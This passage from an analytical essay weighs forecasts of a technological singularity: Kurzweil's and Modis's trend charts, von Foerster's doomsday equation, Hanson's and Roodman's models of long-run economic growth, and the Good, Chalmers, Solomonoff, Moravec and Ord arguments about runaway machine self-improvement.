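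Modis turned the milestones into a testable forecast. He merged the lists into 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter wait means more change. An exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would arrive every six days, and infinite change would follow within a year. A logistic fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), Modis reported that none of the three milestones due by then on the exponential fit had appeared. This is good evidence against the chart as a forecasting tool, but it provides little evidence about computing power.

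His own forecast has not held up well either. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) presents a new list of fourteen human milestones, ending with AI in 2023. That date is fourteen years later than the exponential fit predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic fit predicted. He now expects the next cluster around 2050 and thinks it will add less complexity than AI did.

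### Which trend to measure

Alexander Chislenko, commenting on Vinge in 1998, doubted that anyone knew which curve to watch. Forecasters had first plotted population and then energy use, and the growth of both had slowed. They then turned to expansion into space and, before that had time to slow, to computer memory and speed. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend of its time, and that all of history then looks like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

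This is a sound warning against treating one fast-growing quantity as a measure of overall progress. It cannot show that a particular trend is about to end, and computing power kept growing for decades after he wrote. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes the related complaint that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his technologies and does not mention the many that broke his law.

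Progress can even seem to decline when measured in other ways. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, compared a model of unlimited exponential progress with one in which technology approaches an economic limit. He tested both against lists of historical innovations and against US patents, each relative to population, and the limited model fitted better. He estimated that innovation had peaked in 1873, and that technology had reached 85 percent of its limit and would reach 95 percent in 2038. *The declining rate of technological innovation* (2005) reports his forecast that innovation per head would fall to medieval levels by 2024.

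Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that Huebner's list of some 7,000 events was arbitrary and so could not measure innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Kurzweil's own milestones. According to Reason (2005), patents per head peaked in 1915 and had halved by 1985, but were back at 75 percent of the peak by 1999, so the decline was not steady. Innovation per head can also fall while total innovation rises. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so total innovation could have tripled over that period even as the figure per head fell. A singularity depends on the total, because one invention can serve everyone.

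### The complexity brake

The best-known exchange about Kurzweil's dates took place in *Technology Review* in October 2011. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves opened it with *The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but only after a very long time. They noted that the law of accelerating returns generalises from past progress and, unlike a law of physics, could stop holding at any time.

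Allen and Greaves's main argument was about software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires suitable programs as well as fast hardware, and that researchers could get those programs only by understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these approaches to succeed by 2045.

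Allen and Greaves argued that the first route faces a "complexity brake". The closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Kurzweil's dates would need a huge acceleration in brain science, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign of one. Copying the brain would not avoid the difficulty. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Their objection to building a mind from scratch was that AI programs were still narrow and brittle, and even a program that played chess superbly could do nothing else.

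*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe the predictable behaviour of a gas although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. On software, he cited a benchmark planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

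He answered the complexity brake with an estimate of how much design information a brain can contain. The genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and the roughly half that concerns the brain is smaller than many software systems. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times, and researchers can study the patterns without mapping every connection. This reply shows that a short description of how to grow a brain exists, but not that anyone can work out the brain's methods from it. Myers had rejected the same estimate a year earlier, because the genome builds a brain only through a long series of interactions among proteins and cells, which scientists would also have to understand.

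Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that the singularity does not require understanding. Scanning lets people model and simulate systems they cannot explain. The bird example is a reasonable answer for scanned brains, because a scan may leave out what matters. But Cannon's general point, that people can build a mind without understanding one, proved more important.

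Engineers took the third route and trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text. The networks acquired language, programming and mathematics without anyone first working out how brains do these things. Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would not supply the software on Kurzweil's schedule, and that faster hardware would not be enough, but they wrongly expected building from scratch to remain as slow as it had been. In 2001, Kurzweil had listed trained neural nets that read the world's documents as one possible route, but he considered reverse engineering the brain the most compelling one.

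### The dates against the record

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he rates his past predictions as 86 percent accurate, while outside estimates are lower. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that in the 2005 book he predicted the direction of change well but was less accurate the further ahead he looked.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts came true late or not at all. He expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, but they took two or three years longer. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach the same speed by 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched at $1,599 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard operations per second. Per $1,000, that is about 400 times less than he predicted, or about 50 times less with the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. He also expected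 scientists to understand every region of the brain, which they do not yet. The nanotechnology he expected in the 2020s, able to make almost any product from cheap raw materials, does not exist.

Total computing power has nevertheless grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This figure combines better chips with higher spending, so it corresponds to N × V in Kurzweil's model, not to the computing power that $1,000 buys. It supports continued exponential growth but not a growth rate that keeps rising, although three years are too few to settle the matter.

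Modis was right about S-curves and knees, but the same figures count heavily against him. He thought computing would fall far short of Kurzweil's ultimate projections, mostly because people would stop wanting more of it, as they had stopped wanting faster cars. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most eightfold from its 2012 level of about 3 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, although it is not a conventional microprocessor.

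Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up better than the reasoning behind it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a persona. Kurzweil's own bet on the test, made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, requires interviews lasting hours. A broader measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). AI still fails most of these projects, but human-level AI by 2029 is now a plausible forecast.

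That does not vindicate the law of accelerating returns. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kurzweil's plot of 49 machines does not measure algorithms, and he had expected the decisive algorithms to come from brain scans. If AI reaches the human level by 2029, he will have been right about the date, even though the $1,000 computer fell far short of his curve and the software did not come from brain scans.

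## What the long record of economic growth suggests

Kurzweil's plot of computers covers one technology over one century. Scholars have estimated the world's population and economic output over many thousands of years, and the growth rate seems to have risen over that time. Some of the curves that best fit these estimates have a finite-time singularity, which Kurzweil said his own curve lacked.

### The doomsday equation

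*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, is the best-known attempt to fit such a curve. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, because members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that humans might be an exception. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster.

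In its general form, the idea is that a quantity y grows according to

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

The growth rate, which is dy/dt divided by y, is then s × y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with y. Integrating from a starting value y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a definite time, when y goes to infinity. This takes 1/(B × g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. A population that starts out growing at 2 percent a year reaches infinity in 50 years if B is 1, and in 100 years if B is 0.5. With B equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next take 50, 25 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. With a smaller positive B, the doublings shorten less sharply, but their total time is still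 finite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found a B of almost exactly 1, and the following formula for the population N in year t:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7 percent. The predicted population becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke.

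The date was surprisingly stable. The three authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula fails badly for the distant past, putting the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates, in billions of people.

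| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The formula predicted world population well for three decades, and in 1994 the population was still ahead of the prediction, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* After that, the population quickly fell behind. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016. On November 13, 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

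The acceleration stopped because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reports that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation Roodman cites is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

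Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for much the same change. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, and discussed taxes and laws that might achieve this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from this that they never believed in their doomsday. But they expected control to be extraordinarily difficult, and most of the decline happened without such control. Their curve had fitted two thousand years of data, but it failed because people's behaviour changed in a way that nothing in those data had foreshadowed.

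### Hanson's growth modes

After birth rates fell, population stopped being a good measure of what humanity could do, because people turned extra output into higher living standards rather than more children. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson instead used total world output. He extended estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long back to two million BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds in De Long's data that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, which is the doomsday pattern again. Hanson thought a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last, described the history better.

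Robin Hanson modeled economic output as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the output of an old growth mode and y is the output of a new, faster one. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode, and if a is close to zero, the two blend for a long time. The model that best fit the historical data had three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output | Value of a at its start |
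|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming replaced hunting quickly, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry has spread slowly alongside the older economy, which is why the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, although the fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years.

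Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used. That hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. The comparison overstates the advantage of Hanson's model, because its eight adjustable parameters make it easier to fit to the data than a simple hyperbola, which has three.

Hanson then asked how fast a fourth mode would grow if it sped up growth as much as the earlier ones had. The farming economy doubled about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than the farming economy. His third comparison was with the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and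 2.1 weeks. Within six years of the first noticeable change, such an economy would grow more than it had in the preceding two million years. Hanson expected the transition within about a century, but his methods gave dates from 1976 to 2120, two of which had already passed.

Hanson tested the model by refitting it to data that stopped in 1900. The doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry would dominate moved from 2020 to 2060. The refitted model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

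Since then, economic growth has also slowed when the model required it to speed up. The two modes count equally at the crossover in 2020, which implies that the world economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. According to Roodman, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

### What explosive growth would require

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what would have to happen in the economy for growth to explode. He treated growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment. Technology determines which projects are possible and how well they pay. Human nature determines how much people will save at a given rate of return, because people discount the future and dislike risk. He assumed that technology changes a great deal over time and human nature very little.

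With his standard value for risk aversion, the return A that investment must earn before people will save a fraction s is

A = (p − n) / (i − s)

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, and i is the share of an investment's benefits that goes to the investor. The rest goes to others, such as firms that copy an invention. The economy grows at the rate s × A. For 1995, Hanson used a p of 3 percent, an n of 1.4 percent and, somewhat arbitrarily, an i of 0.5. He estimated s at 0.34, so A was 10 percent and growth was 3.4 percent. If s rose to 0.45, growth would be about 14 percent, and at 0.49 it would be 78 percent. Growth rises without limit as s approaches i, if technology offers enough projects with such returns.

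That condition is hard to meet, because the return that matters is the one on the worst project anyone still undertakes. A technology that makes a few kinds of project very profitable does not change that return much. Competitors also race to be first, so they start each project as soon as it is barely profitable and use up the extra profit it would have earned later. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. Even if generating electricity cost nothing, consumers would still pay for its delivery, which Hanson thought was most of the price. Putting cheap computers to use likewise requires people who understand both computing and the business at hand, and training them takes years.

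Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to set off explosive growth unless it improved almost every form of capital, but that all technologies together might do so in about 150 years. He estimated that the ratio of s to i had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995, and at that pace it would reach 100 percent around 2150. This date is weak, since he inferred the ratios from his own model at only four points in time, and he called the growth figure for 1750 very crude. The condition that a single technology must improve almost every form of capital is more useful. It explains why decades of exponential improvement in computers had not produced exponential improvement in everything else, and advocates of a singularity have to show that some technology meets it. Machines that could replace most human labour are the obvious candidate, and Hanson took them seriously.

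### A model with random shocks

David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, modeled the acceleration of economic growth with better statistics than earlier researchers, who had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as error. He added random shocks to the power law, because a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and so changes all later growth. He also added a small term for depreciation, and fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC.

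He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is well above zero, so the model has a finite-time singularity. Starting from the output of 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, and the probability that no explosion would ever occur was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. That probability doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

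Roodman argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. Many people can use an idea at once without using it up. In an example from Open Philanthropy's account, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology as well doubles it again, to four, which leaves four times as much to reinvest. If every input then rises from two units to six, output rises to 36. The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth instead because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people invest in it.

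Roodman suggests that when a model reaches a singularity, with infinite output, it has been applied beyond the conditions it describes and some neglected factor has begun to matter. One such factor is the time innovations take to spread, which alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. Another is natural resources. When he added them to a simulation, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed to almost nothing. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might surge, most plausibly because of AI, or crash.

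This is a sensible reading of a strange result, but the predicted date deserves little trust. By the formula for the time to infinity, an explosion in 28 years with a B of 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000. By 2025 the required rate had risen above 8 percent, while actual growth was about 3 percent. The predicted date also moves later as data is added. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median explosion came in 2031, and including the next 19 years delayed it by 16 years.

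### Poor data and steady growth

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) tests the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of agriculture until the twentieth century. Nobody measured output or population for most of that period. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also found very little support for a long acceleration in the archaeological data. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a long acceleration did.

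In a long reply beneath the post, a commenter accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. If the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration in that period could disappear. But the commenter points out that the reliable data, from 1500 onwards, show growth speeding up, and that a continuous curve needs fewer assumptions than several separate growth modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

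Roodman had raised and lowered the ancient figures by their estimated margins of error, and the projected date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. But in each test he shifted all the figures in the same direction, so the tests do not answer Garfinkel's worry that the shape of the curve before 1500 is mostly guesswork. However, Garfinkel was testing whether B equals 1, and any B above zero produces a singularity. His evidence leaves the ancient pattern unknown and does not show that growth was steady.

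The best data are recent, and they are the least favourable to a singularity. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. The American record is informative because rich countries can grow only as fast as they find new methods, while poorer ones can also copy existing methods. Much of the rise in world growth came from countries catching up and from a growing population, and neither can continue indefinitely. Roodman answers that the steady growth may be temporary, because no theory explains it as simply as his model explains acceleration. That is possible, but the lack of a good theory does not make the observation less reliable.

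Growth has slowed. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water transformed daily life, and people can make such changes only once. American output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014, despite the spread of computers. Gordon expected slow growth to continue for at least another 25 years. His history is strong evidence against a smooth acceleration, but his forecast is less secure because it assumes that no coming invention will match the earlier ones.

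William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, tested for an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model, ever cheaper computing leads to explosive growth only if it can readily replace other inputs, such as labour. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and hold growth down. An economy on its way to a singularity should therefore show faster productivity growth, faster wage growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income had risen, as had information technology's share of capital, but he calculated that these trends would take roughly a century to reach the levels a singularity requires.

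These tests are good evidence that no gradual approach to a singularity was already under way, but they would give little warning of a sudden one. In Hanson's illustration of a new growth mode, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in one year and by 6 percent in the next, which is the first year the change is noticeable. Nordhaus's data also end before the AI systems of the 2020s.

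### How much two transitions can show

Hanson's three modes contain two transitions in about 26 doublings of world output. If his modes are real and every doubling carries the same chance of another transition, the best estimate of that chance is about 8 percent. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, output will double about four more times by 2100, which makes the chance of a new mode this century roughly one in four. But with only two past cases, a standard 95 percent interval for the chance this century runs from 4 percent to about two thirds. The estimate of how fast the new mode would be is no more certain. Hanson's narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks comes from three ratios, one of which compares an economy with the size of animal brains.

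Economic growth rates have changed enormously at least once, around the Industrial Revolution, and few people expected it. It is therefore wrong to assume that growth must continue at its present pace because it always has. The earlier change is a good reason to take the possibility of another seriously, but the record does not show when another would happen, or that one must.

The long record offers a clue about why growth accelerated. In Kremer's account, more people had more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. This loop weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer added as many people. Machines that could do research would restore the loop, because an economy could then turn output directly into more researchers. Whether growth would then run away depends on how much each improvement in the machines helps to produce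 the next one, which can't be inferred from population estimates, even those covering ten thousand years.

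## How machine self-improvement is supposed to run away

Good's few sentences about machines that design machines contain most of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Later writers have mainly tried to quantify his argument or fill a gap in it.

### Good's argument

As premises and conclusions, Good's reasoning runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
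2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The third statement follows from the first two. The fourth does not follow from the third, because a machine that designs better than any human might still be unable to design anything better than itself.

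Chalmers filled part of this gap. If humans built the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can build. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can build a machine better than any they can build, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so each machine in the series surpasses the one that built it. The argument does not establish by how much, and the improvements could become negligible after a few generations.

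Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design the later generations, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also attached a condition to his most famous line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. *Technological singularity* quotes the full sentence, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky both omit this condition when they quote the passage.

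### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers restated the argument with three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers was defending a much slower version than Vinge or Yudkowsky, since by "before long" he meant within centuries and by "soon after" he meant within decades. For him, a superintelligence had to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each of his premises also has an exception for "defeaters", such as a war that halts research or a decision not to build the next system.

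The second premise depends on people reaching human-level AI by a method they can extend to produce greater intelligence. Programmers can usually improve a program, but some ways of making a mind can't be extended like this. Chalmers notes that better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Similarly, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent than the original.

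Good's explosion depends on the third premise, which Chalmers supports with his proportionality thesis. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is true and the first machine above the human level surpasses its maker by δ, every later machine surpasses its own maker by at least δ, and enough steps of that size will reach any level.

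Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might produce only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the size of successive gains, with the starting level of intelligence set at 1.

| Gain in successive generations | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | Generations to reach 100 |
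|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 | 13,781 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.67 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

In the last row, every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but even if the series never ends, none reaches 22 percent above the starting level. In the middle row, intelligence has no upper limit, but it grows too slowly for that to matter in practice.

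The computer scientist Drew McDermott pressed this objection in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012). He called the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that McDermott had overlooked a definition. The argument concerns machines that each surpass their maker by at least the fixed amount δ, so the increases cannot shrink towards zero.

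Chalmers is right about the form of the argument, but his answer only moves the objection to one of the premises. If gains do shrink, at some point no new machine will surpass its maker by δ, and the premise that one always will is false. Chalmers accepted that McDermott could question that premise, and called proportionality the key issue. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

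His own defence of the thesis is fairly thin. He argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have invented nothing important. This suggests that a little more ability can determine whether something gets invented at all, but it doesn't show that the invention will be a proportionately better inventor, as the thesis requires.

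A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who surpasses all others at teaching. The superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, probably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. That limit may not apply to machines, since they can change their own hardware and software, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument can't establish an explosion without facts about the thing being improved.

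The thesis also depends on a scale of intelligence. Chalmers noted that if the argument works on one scale, it will fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore offered a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it brought no progress in science or strategy.

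*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an AI agent and its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. An agent can get better at its tasks in every round while the improver stays the same. Rising task scores alone therefore do not show that the loop Good described has begun.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

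Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, modelled a runaway in computing power. In the simplest version, engineers double the speed of computers every two years until AI systems take over the work. Each doubling then also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

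The doublings shorten as they do in the doomsday equation, and the model reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year.

The model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is more gradual, because machines join the human researchers as money allows. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With spending at a constant rate R,

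dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, the community grows by the amount of computing the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

With any spending at all, c reaches infinity at a definite time. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With an R of 0.1 it takes 11.1 years, and with 0.01 it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because the loop soon contributes far more than the money does.

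Like Roodman, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that the doubtful part of his equations was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially forever. He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case.

Hans Moravec asked how strong the feedback has to be. In Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, W is the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers. He first assumed that V = e^W, so that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed. If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to it in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = 1 + V. With the clock set to reach zero at the singularity, the solution is

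V = 1 / (e^(−t) − 1)

Suppose that people working alone would double speed every two years. The next table compares Moravec's curve with that human-only trend.

| Time before the singularity | Speed as a multiple of the human-only trend |
|---|---|
| 8.7 years | 1.05 |
| 5.8 years | 1.16 |
| 2.9 years | 1.6 |
| 3.5 months | 10.5 |
| 11 days | 100 |

Almost nine years before the end, the loop has added only 5 percent to the speed of computers, which few people would notice.

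Moravec considered V = e^W, in which speed (V) grows exponentially with knowledge (W), too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. To his surprise, he found that the equations still produced a singularity even if speed grew only as the square of knowledge. When speed was proportional to knowledge, they produced ordinary exponential growth instead.

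Four years later, Moravec looked for the exact boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) shows that a quantity x growing at the rate x^p has a singularity whenever p is above 1, as in the power-law models of economic growth. If the rate is x × (1 + log x), growth is doubly exponential, like Kurzweil's curve, and there is no singularity. Squaring the logarithm in that formula brings the singularity back. A difference in feedback too small to measure can therefore determine whether the curve has a vertical asymptote.

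### Ord's conditions for an asymptote

These equations are continuous, so each improvement immediately helps with the next one. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, points out that real improvements come in steps. A new chip speeds up research only after someone has designed and manufactured it, and a new model helps only after training. The generation time is the length of one cycle of improvement.

If each turn takes a fixed time, only finitely many turns fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the steps become. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things:

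- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's puzzles about endlessly divided journeys.
- The gains from the turns must add up to more than any finite amount.

A generation time that approaches zero isn't enough for a runaway, because the total time can still grow without limit. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, so a thousand take 15 years and a million take 29. If the machines are instead n² times as fast, all the generations together take only 3.3 years. Moravec had already found that a linear speed-up isn't enough to keep the total finite but a quadratic one is.

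The size of each gain matters little to whether capability reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Ord's examples, each turn multiplies the system's capability A by 2^A, but the generation time falls only as 1/n, so capability stays finite at any given time. In another, the nth turn adds just 1/n to capability, but the generation time falls as 1/n^1.01, so capability does reach infinity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and developing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

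A floor of three months per turn changes the simple version of Solomonoff's example as follows.

| End of year | Doubling every two years | Halving times, no floor | Halving times, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 537 million |

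The asymptote disappears, and from the fourth turn onwards speed grows exponentially, multiplying by sixteen each year. It passes 1,000 times its starting value after five years and three months, compared with twenty years for a steady doubling every two years.

The example assumes that each turn only doubles speed, even when the machines can do thousands of times more work in three months. If they used the extra work to make larger improvements, growth would keep accelerating but still have no asymptote. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, much more likely than an asymptote. He also expects this growth to end. In the sequence he finds plausible, growth speeds up as machines replace human researchers, settles into a fast exponential when the generation time stops falling, and levels off as the system nears a ceiling. That ceiling could come from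 the hardware, the training data or the design of the first system, and may be well below the physical limits of intelligence.

An observer in the middle of such a process could not tell how it would end. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 looks as if it is approaching a vertical asymptote, but if the pattern continued, capability would stay finite at every date. Ord therefore wants AI companies to measure their generation times and suggests that governments might require them to report the figures.

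### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

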